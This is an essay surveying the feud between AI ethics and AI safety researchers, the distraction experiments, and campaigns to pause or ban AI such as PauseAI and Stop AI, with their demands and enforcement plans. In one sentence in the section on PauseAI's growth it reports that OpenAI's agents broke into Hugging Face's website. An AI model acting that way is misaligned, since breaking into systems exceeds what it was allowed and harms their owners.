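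The safety camp's letter asked for a halt, while the ethicists asked for disclosure and liability, which are ways of shaping the technology. Someone could consistently have supported both. The four ethicists agreed with parts of the letter, including its proposal to watermark synthetic media and its objection to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. Their deeper complaint was that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from a company to a machine. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Gebru also says in a TIME profile that imagining a sentient machine helps to hide the poorly paid people who do much of the work.

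The second document appeared on 30 May. In a single sentence, its signatories called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The statement did not require anyone to stop, disclose or pay for anything. The pause letter would have delayed the laboratories by six months, but Altman and Hassabis could sign this statement without changing their work, which gave critics better grounds for suspicion than the letter had. Soon afterwards, *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial along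 with a dismissive *Washington Post* article from the following week.

### Does fear of extinction sell AI?

Ethicists claim that extinction talk works as marketing, because a product that might end the world must be powerful, and powerful products attract money. Bender, long suspicious of the sales pitch, argues in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

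Bristow and colleagues describe several ways companies can profit from talk of existential risk. It generates publicity, helps with recruitment, and adds to the sense of a race that attracts investors. It can also make company executives look like the only people qualified to advise regulators, and draw regulators' attention to hypothetical machines and away from copyright, surveillance and pay. Media companies profit too, because stories about doom attract readers. All of this can happen without anyone lying, since even an academic who sincerely fears a product may be helping to sell it.

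Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think this gets cause and effect wrong. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral.) Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction drove the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more such systems then alarmed people. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. Playing up the dangers of AI would be risky for a company, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation now.

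Employees' experience also counts against the claim that warnings of AI doom are marketing. Hinton said in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling authorities about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the dangers of AI would be unlikely to silence the people best placed to describe them.

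This is a good answer to the stronger claim that companies invented the fear or spread it on purpose, but a weaker answer to Bristow and colleagues. A company can benefit from a vague reputation for dangerous power and still want to hide a particular test that went wrong. The complaint about OpenAI was also only an allegation. Gebru's departure is the same sort of evidence from AI ethics. Companies seem to dislike specific criticism of their products, whether it concerns bias or catastrophe.

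The marketing claim is harder to apply to people who have nothing to sell. In May 2026 Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna discussed a warning by the American senator Bernie Sanders on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Sanders had said that the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Bender thought it "so terrible" that Sanders, of all people, was talking this way, and a guest said Sanders had simply believed the story. He may have, but he was using the fear of catastrophe to attack the companies, so it is hard to see his warning as advertising.

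### Do the idea's origins discredit it?

Another claim is that the fear of extinction rests on objectionable philosophy. The reply to the pause letter blamed "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists hold that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They therefore consider extinction uniquely bad, because it would prevent all those future lives.

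Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended this criticism in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They wanted to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in the field, the question that opens DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share many members and some large hopes, such as enhancing human minds and bodies with technology, creating superhuman machines and settling space. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racism, contempt for disabled people and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

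They call on researchers to "work on defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" and give up trying to build a machine that knows everything. This demand deserves more attention than the acronym. Engineers can list what a program for reading mammograms must do and test whether it does it, but nobody can write such a list for a system that is supposed to do any task. The demand opposes only one kind of AI, and many people who fear losing control of AGI could agree with it without accepting any of the claims about eugenics.

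Torres doubts that safety advocates who now want a slowdown can be trusted as allies. According to Häggström, Torres expects them to join the accelerationists as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find it absurd to pair safety advocates with accelerationists, but he now concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing. He still calls Gebru and Torres's method "grievance archaeology" and accuses them of cutting a quotation unfairly. Hinton had said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out the end of the sentence, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently."

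An idea can be true even if its origins are objectionable. To separate the question of where AI safety came from from the question of whether it is right, Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and the particular conceptions people have of it. A person can reject a conception of AI safety in which humanity is destined to build AGI and still want the concept. Similarly, Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but is now less keen to use it in public, since anyone can object to being killed by AI in a few years without first forming a view about people in the distant future.

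This seems a sufficient reply on whether the danger is real. It doesn't settle who should be trusted to decide whether to build AGI, and the beliefs of founders and funders do matter to that question.

### "Schism" and the false binary

In July 2023 Bender published an essay called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She objected that the word wrongly implies that AI ethics and AI safety were once united. She also gave a harsh explanation, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, of why the topic of extinction appeals to the powerful: they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

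The history mostly supports her point about the word. Bristow and colleagues also find that the fields grew out of different disciplines, and that many safety researchers belong to a community formed around existential risk. The two groups shared a programme at the first AIES in 2018, but that falls far short of having been a single group.

Separate origins don't explain the hostility, since many fields ignore each other without quarrelling. For Bristow and colleagues, one root of this quarrel is a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally think that if development continues, people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethicists generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. As a result, the two sides also disagree about urgency and money, and doubt each other's good faith. People who think the danger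 is imaginary can suspect that a scientist who keeps raising it is foolish or paid to say so, while people who think it is real can conclude that a colleague who calls it a distraction is helping to get people killed.

Safety and ethics research also differ in their values. Safety research tends to start from the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But Bristow and colleagues argue that it is inaccurate to sort everyone into two camps on this basis. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Security specialists, open-source developers and much of the world outside the rich countries fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues fear that repeating the stereotypes will make people live up to them. The subject was sensitive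 enough that they withheld some of their references, partly to protect individuals.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives their view some support. Each expert could pick the three of 24 risks that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%, so opinion was rather scattered, and the top five mix the typical subjects of both fields. We can't tell from the totals whether the same person picked risks from both fields. The division between ethics and safety seems to me a fair description of the disagreement about uncontrollable AI, but a poor one of the people involved.

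### Does attention to one take it from the other?

The ethicists' most testable claim is that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. Häggström treats this as the main source of conflict. He describes two neighbouring fields, A and B, within a larger subject, C. If the attention available to C is fixed, any attention A gains comes from B. But news about A may also make people more interested in C, and some of that interest may go to B.

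Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 60 stories a month about AI ethics and 40 about AI safety. If there is only room for 100 and safety gains 20, ethics falls to 40. If the open letters instead double total coverage to 200 stories and the two fields split it evenly, ethics gets 100. Its coverage has then grown by two-thirds while its share has dropped from 60% to 50%, so both sides could cite true figures. Silva and Oduro's finding that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers by 2025 shows a change in relative position, but doesn't on its own show whether ethics research shrank.

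Häggström cites two early attempts to test whether concern about AI safety crowds out concern about AI ethics. Grunewald compared several indicators before and after the letters of 2023, and concluded that attention and resources for AI ethics had grown substantially over the rest of that year. GPT-4 had just been released and much else was happening, so the comparison can't show that the letters caused the growth. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

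Häggström, who says his sympathies are with the safety side, found that demands for the other side to be quieter came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. Safety people mostly had no complaint about ethicists' work and were annoyed only at being told to stop talking. That may be accurate, but safety people also have more money and better access, so they have less reason to complain about attention. Bristow and colleagues also record safety advocates dismissing ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" and gloating about their own press coverage.

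### What headlines did to 10,800 people

The largest experimental test described here so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while the control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within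 ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. If these headlines distract people from immediate harms, the changes for those harms should be negative. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once.

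| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
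| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted *P* of 0.45 puts its estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, which can be used to calculate roughly how large a distraction effect the study could have missed.

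Standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

The third study is therefore consistent with a loss of about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, but not with one as large as in the second. The results may differ because the second study included Britons, or because its participants each rated one statement per category, while those in the third rated all of them.

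People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely. Yet they rated the two about equal in impact *if they occurred*, which is strange because existential harm includes human extinction. Some participants may have been unable to set aside their disbelief in existential harm when answering. Hoes and Gilardi also recognised that the first study's "capability" question was muddled because it asked how likely AI was to cause the problem, so they separated the measures in the later studies.

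The main limitation of the experiments is that the five headlines about extinction didn't replace reading about bias, because the control group wasn't reading about bias either. A newspaper editor has limited space on the front page and has to choose between stories. The experiments can show whether fear of extinction reduces people's other worries shortly after reading, but not whether stories about extinction displace other stories, or whether months of such coverage would gradually weaken those worries.

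In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the safety side, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence that concern about long-term risks doesn't distract individuals from present ones, but ethicists who complain about distraction are usually talking about funders, regulators and the press.

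### Money, staff and legislators' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. It also cites a contrary view from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

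Extinction warnings have reached people with power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe in *AI going rogue?* (2026) how the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement's warning to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission made Yoshua Bengio, a prominent signatory of the pause letter, chair of a working group on its code of practice for AI. These events are evidence of influence, but to show crowding out, someone would also have to identify a hearing, post or grant that ethicists would otherwise have had.

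Legislation in 2024 gave little sign that concern about extinction was crowding out concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These are a few examples chosen to answer an argument, and policy can change quickly. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though too much concern about extinction is an unlikely reason.

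Counting laws by subject would also miss a complaint about vocabulary. In November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. This included the harms that ethicists emphasize, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that she had still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's analysis helps to explain the worry, since questions about power and redress don't reduce to preventing harm. Those questions could drop off the agenda even if present harms were added to it.

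Extinction may not compete strongly with other AI concerns for the general public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, argue from message testing that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They also say that campaigns built around extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

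Crowding out is most plausible where a budget is fixed and the two concerns need different remedies. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs exist. Their example is removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing against a system with dangerous goals. If a regulator with ten technical staff assigns some of them to that work, fewer are left to test for loss of control. To measure the effect, researchers would need to track grants, staff and committee time over several years, and estimate what each field would have received without the other's advocacy. Headline experiments can't provide that estimate, even with large samples.

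## What do campaigns to halt AI want stopped?

Most people who argued over the 2023 letters wanted to change how companies build and use AI, but a few small organisations want to stop part of that work. Their demands range from a temporary halt on the largest models to the destruction of every model as capable as GPT-4.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups, in 2023, after the pause letter. Stop AI followed in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most radical of the groups and describes its members blocking the doors of OpenAI. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, lobbies politicians instead of holding demonstrations, and has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation,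 designs treaties. David Krueger has founded Evitable to "inform and organize the public to confront societal-scale risks of AI", which does not specify what, if anything, the public should stop.

### The demands side by side

The groups sometimes revise their demands. PauseAI (2024) set the threshold at GPT-4, while PauseAI (2025) asks less specifically for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". In the table below, the ControlAI entry relies on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Akash Wasil and ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti. The MIRI entry relies on *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk by a MIRI researcher who warned that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it. The table includes the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, because of the statement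 on superintelligence it published in October 2025.

| | What should stop | For how long | What would end the halt | Who would enforce it | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | No fixed date | Developers can guarantee safety, and the systems are under democratic control | An international agency under a treaty | Lawful protest and lobbying |
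| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above, including existing models | Permanently | Nothing | Governments, with a new federal agency in the United States | Non-violent civil disobedience, including illegal blockades |
| MIRI (Scher's talk) | Large training runs and some AI research | No fixed date | Researchers learn how to develop AI safely | An international body under a treaty | Treaty design and policy work |
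| ControlAI (Miotti's draft) | Training above a global limit on computing power | No fixed date | Experts and policymakers are confident of safety | An international organisation under a treaty | Lobbying and advertising |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Superintelligence | No fixed date | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Left open | A public statement with famous signatories |
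| Pull the Plug | Whatever citizens' assemblies vote to stop | Assemblies decide | Assemblies decide | The British government | Marches and non-violent direct action |

Pull the Plug, a British group, differs from the other campaigns because its demand is about who makes decisions on AI. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions. An assembly could vote to ban data centres or to change nothing. In *About Us*, the group's organisers write that they are "not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". The group's name is easy to misunderstand, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian news report, describes it as fighting for a ban on AI.

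### When would building resume?

If a company produced strong evidence in 2030 that it could control its next model, a six-month pause like the one in the 2023 letter would have ended years earlier, whether or not anyone had learned anything from it. PauseAI would want an international agency to check the evidence, and would also ask whether the model was under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute's statement would require broad agreement among scientists that the evidence was sound, as well as public support for the system. Stop AI would oppose the model regardless of the evidence.

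PauseAI's "pause" and the institute's "prohibition" therefore have much the same structure. Neither has an end date, and both would last indefinitely if nobody met the conditions. PauseAI accepts that researchers may never solve alignment, in which case it says "we should never allow training of such systems". Its *FAQ* describes the demand as a "ban" that would hold until people know how to build "provably safe AI". Calling this a pause is reasonable because it has a condition for resuming, but supporters who expect a short delay may be disappointed.

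The clearer difference is in the target. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could go far beyond GPT-4 without building superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. The narrow target and the lack of detail probably helped the institute gather such an unlikely group. They could agree without settling how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

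The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

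In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a small research and campaigning group, proposes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. PauseAI would instead stop development until someone showed that it was safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, companies could keep building under the treaty but not under PauseAI's proposal.

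### Why Stop AI wants a permanent ban

Stop AI argues that no experiment could prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction. This is an extreme form of Krueger's assurance problem. The group concludes that "AI safety is an illusion" and that nobody should therefore build AGI, even to cure cancer.

The premise is sound, but it applies to every technology. People accept bridges and vaccines without proof that they will stay safe forever. Stop AI would answer that a collapsed bridge doesn't kill everyone. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence for AGI, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be strong enough. The argument also leaves out mathematical guarantees, which don't rest on experiments. PauseAI also wants something close to proof, but it leaves open whether researchers can supply it.

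Stop AI wants an American agency whose staff understand AI at an expert level, do not profit from it and "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". The last requirement would make the ban hard to reverse, because an official who came to think that someone had solved the problem would no longer qualify for the job.

The ban would also cover very small neural networks. Stop AI first wants governments to destroy any network trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. It then wants to lower the limit to 10¹², which it says would still allow some specialised tools. A modern AI chip that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach that total in 2.5 thousandths of a second. Stop AI seems to have confused total operations with speed, because it compares its limit with the 80 teraFLOPS of IBM's Watson computer, which is a number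 of operations *per second*. Taken literally, the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network now in use. Stop AI would phase them out gradually, though it adds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

Stop AI answers "not necessarily" when asked whether it wants to ban all AI, but its other demands include an end to all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to the use of AI in mass surveillance and censorship. It also wants members of a profession to be able to vote to keep AI tools out of their work, and a ban on insurers using software that wrongly refuses claims because of race or age. Several of these demands use bans to address concerns of AI ethics.

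### How an enforceable halt would work

Under PauseAI's 2024 proposal, a halt would start with an international summit where leaders would negotiate a treaty. PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign, which, taken literally, would allow one small state to hold up the agreement. But it also urges the United States, or even California alone, to begin at once, since most of the leading companies are there. It doesn't expect any country to pause for long while its rivals continue.

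The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval to train a model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some models of that size can run on a phone, so the agency would have to license much ordinary work.

The prohibition itself would start much higher. Unless its developers could guarantee safety, nobody could train a general AI system that met any of these tests:

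- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations;
- its developers or regulators expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The last test covers small models that are unusually capable, but someone has to predict a model's abilities before training it. The tests of size and computing are easier to check because developers choose a model's size and can estimate the computing it will need. A specialised system, such as one that looks for cancer in medical images, would remain legal.

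The agency would then have to find anyone who trained a forbidden model in secret. It could do this because large training runs need a lot of hardware. For a chip with the speed given above, the arithmetic is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 289,000 chip-days

A company would reach the limit in about 29 days with 10,000 chips, but would need almost eight years with 100. Ten thousand chips at 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity supplier. PauseAI would have inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers, track where chips and money go, and monitor energy use. It would also reward whistleblowers and have chips report on their own use. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch at the start of the supply chain.

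It is easier to locate the chips than to determine how they are being used. Scher uses past arms control agreements as a model but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. An operator could use the same data centre to train a forbidden model one month and forecast the weather the next. PauseAI therefore wants supervision both before and during training. Independent testers would then look for dangerous capabilities before anyone could release the model, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone.

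Over time the limit would stop working. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a tenth, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what used to take 10,000 chips, and the run would fall below the limit. PauseAI expects that people may one day be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, enforced in the same way as laws against illegal pornography, and limiting improvements in computer chips. These measures would affect many people who have nothing to do with AGI, and are probably the hardest part of the plan to defend. But without something like them, the halt would fail once the technology became cheap.

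PauseAI and Stop AI have different plans for getting China to halt AI development. PauseAI says the treaty would need China's signature and argues that a government that values control so highly has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI. Stop AI wants to achieve a halt in the United States first. If the Chinese and Russian governments then refused to stop, it would help people in those countries resist them peacefully, and it says its members "should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance". Neither plan covers what would happen if a major power signed an agreement to stop and then broke it.

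### How Stop AI split from PauseAI

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026), they shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. PauseAI also says its leaders refused to let the two men take illegal direct action. Reichstadter had come from other protest movements. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the end of the national right to abortion.

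Stop AI called its members to a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance on 21 October 2024. It claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. One of the group's organisers was more modest in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), writing that a blockade could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. Police arrested three protesters at OpenAI in February 2025, including Reichstadter. The group saw the resulting trial as a chance to put the danger of extinction before a jury. A public defender's investigator served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage.

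The longer plan is based on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Stop AI summarises it as showing that peaceful movements usually succeed against tyrannical governments once 3.5% of the population takes part, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. Toppling a government is a different goal from making it ban something, and Stop AI concedes that it cites the number only to show the power of peaceful protest. Stop AI also credits Just Stop Oil's blockades with ending new British oil and gas licences. That policy arrived with a new government in 2024, so it is hard to say how much the blockades contributed.

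PauseAI stays within the law, and its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* presents the group as a movement that brings citizens, politicians and companies together. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer, considers direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it turns the public against the whole cause. This seems to conflict with PauseAI's claim in its FAQ that there is "no evidence" that a protest backfires unless it is violent. Fournes may still be right that illegal protest loses public sympathy, but PauseAI should then drop the broader claim in its FAQ.

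### Stop AI's quarrel with AI safety, and Torres's support

Stop AI treats much of the AI safety community as an opponent. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio. The group has also criticised Yudkowsky, even though he campaigns against the race to build AGI. Transformer, which reported these incidents, receives most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work.

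Stop AI's hostility to safety research follows from its premise that nobody can ever control an AGI. If that is true, research into controlling one can't make anyone safer, and it may help companies by making their work look responsible. On this view, a safety researcher at Anthropic does more harm than an engineer who makes no promises about safety. Someone who thinks the problem is very hard but solvable would instead want more safety research during a pause. ControlAI also attacks the safety establishment, but without accepting Stop AI's premise. It has written more than 500 words of criticism of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, while pursuing its aims through parliaments.

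Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism and longtermism, was one of Stop AI's best-known supporters, and appeared in the first episode of its podcast and posted a photograph in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. Torres expects safety advocates to change sides once they think they have solved alignment. Stop AI has ruled out doing so, and it also campaigns against several present harms. These positions are the most likely explanation for the alliance, though Torres doesn't necessarily accept everything in Stop AI's proposal. When a senior member allegedly renounced non-violence in November 2025, both Torres and the organisation denounced him.

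That autumn Stop AI's members had already elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought talk of extinction could frighten people into doing nothing. The group had begun to talk about other harms as well. Morgan writes that Kirchner apparently disliked the softer message and stormed out of a planning meeting. Reichstadter had left in August after earlier disputes.

### The hunger strikes

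On 1 September 2025, soon after leaving Stop AI, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately and repair the harm they had already done. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Waite (2025) interviewed the protesters there for the magazine *Dazed* in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*.

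Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. The strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company responded. Unlike a blockade, a hunger strike needs only one committed person and usually breaks no law. Elliot Callender, aged 22, has since gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic and reached his tenth day on 2 December 2026, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

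### Is PauseAI "anti-AGI"?

When Transformer's guide first described the groups as opposed to AI, PauseAI supporters complained. One wrote, "Pause AI is not anti-AI, we are anti-AGI", and blamed the confusion mostly on lobbyists for large technology companies. Transformer added a note that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI. In its FAQ, PauseAI says that most of its people "consider themselves techno-optimists" and that many are gadget lovers or work in AI development.

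PauseAI's demands partly support this. It would leave specialised systems alone and says almost all existing AI would remain legal, but it would stop training well short of AGI. It doesn't think GPT-4 is an existential threat, or that most of its immediate successors will be, but it chose a low limit so that nobody reaches the dangerous level by accident. The models people now use every day are far more capable than GPT-4, so a government that had adopted the 2024 proposal at the time might have prevented most of them.

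"Anti-AGI" accurately describes PauseAI's purpose, but some of its other demands would restrict much weaker technology. The group would ban training on copyrighted material, which would affect a modest image generator as much as a frontier model, and it would consider limits on faster chips.

Nobody appears to have published a survey that could confirm the claim about techno-optimists. It is plausible for the leadership, since Fournes spent years in machine learning and Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, is an AI safety researcher, but newer supporters may be different. One organiser has described a community that includes artists worried about copyright, actors protecting their digital likenesses and climate activists. Miller found that people who stopped to talk at a London Underground station were worried about children's thinking skills and sloppy work in offices. If many people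 like these join, the average member may like technology less than the founders do.

### Size, money and growth

The best recent figures on PauseAI come from *Pull the plug*, an October 2026 article reposted on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. The Croatian report credits the same facts to the *Guardian*. By then PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. Weekly volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Hugging Face, an AI company. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". These are PauseAI's own numbers, and people who sign up after alarming news may not stay.

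Attendance at protests has been much smaller. PauseAI (2026) claimed that more than 300 people joined a march it organised in London that February with Pull the Plug and others, and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, which is a much easier demand to meet than a treaty.

PauseAI has had little money compared with the billions that investors have put into generative AI. Its leaders said in mid-2026 that the organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last only until October. They estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand faster and pay for advertising.

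Pull the Plug is smaller still, with about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson founded it at the end of 2025, and it launched publicly in January 2026. Some of its activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion and brought those groups' methods with them. In the autumn of 2026, four members planned to disrupt a London dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" until people wrestled them out of the door, then posted the video on Instagram. The group's *Let People Control AI* announced a national march for 5 December to demand regulation and more democratic control of AI. Its backer is an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry.

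## Who opposes AI for reasons other than extinction?

Much of the opposition to AI has little to do with superintelligence. Residents fight data centres, workers and artists defend their livelihoods, and some scholars think that certain systems should not exist. Other critics call themselves Luddites, object on religious grounds, or belong to the populist right. Few of these people want to stop all AI, but unlike PauseAI and Stop AI, some have already stopped part of it.

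### Residents against data centres

Residents' complaints are mostly practical. People in Ohio feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). They also complained that officials told them too little. Contracts sometimes prevent officials from saying more. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI, describes a developer in Peculiar, Missouri, whose non-disclosure agreements stopped elected representatives from sharing details with residents.

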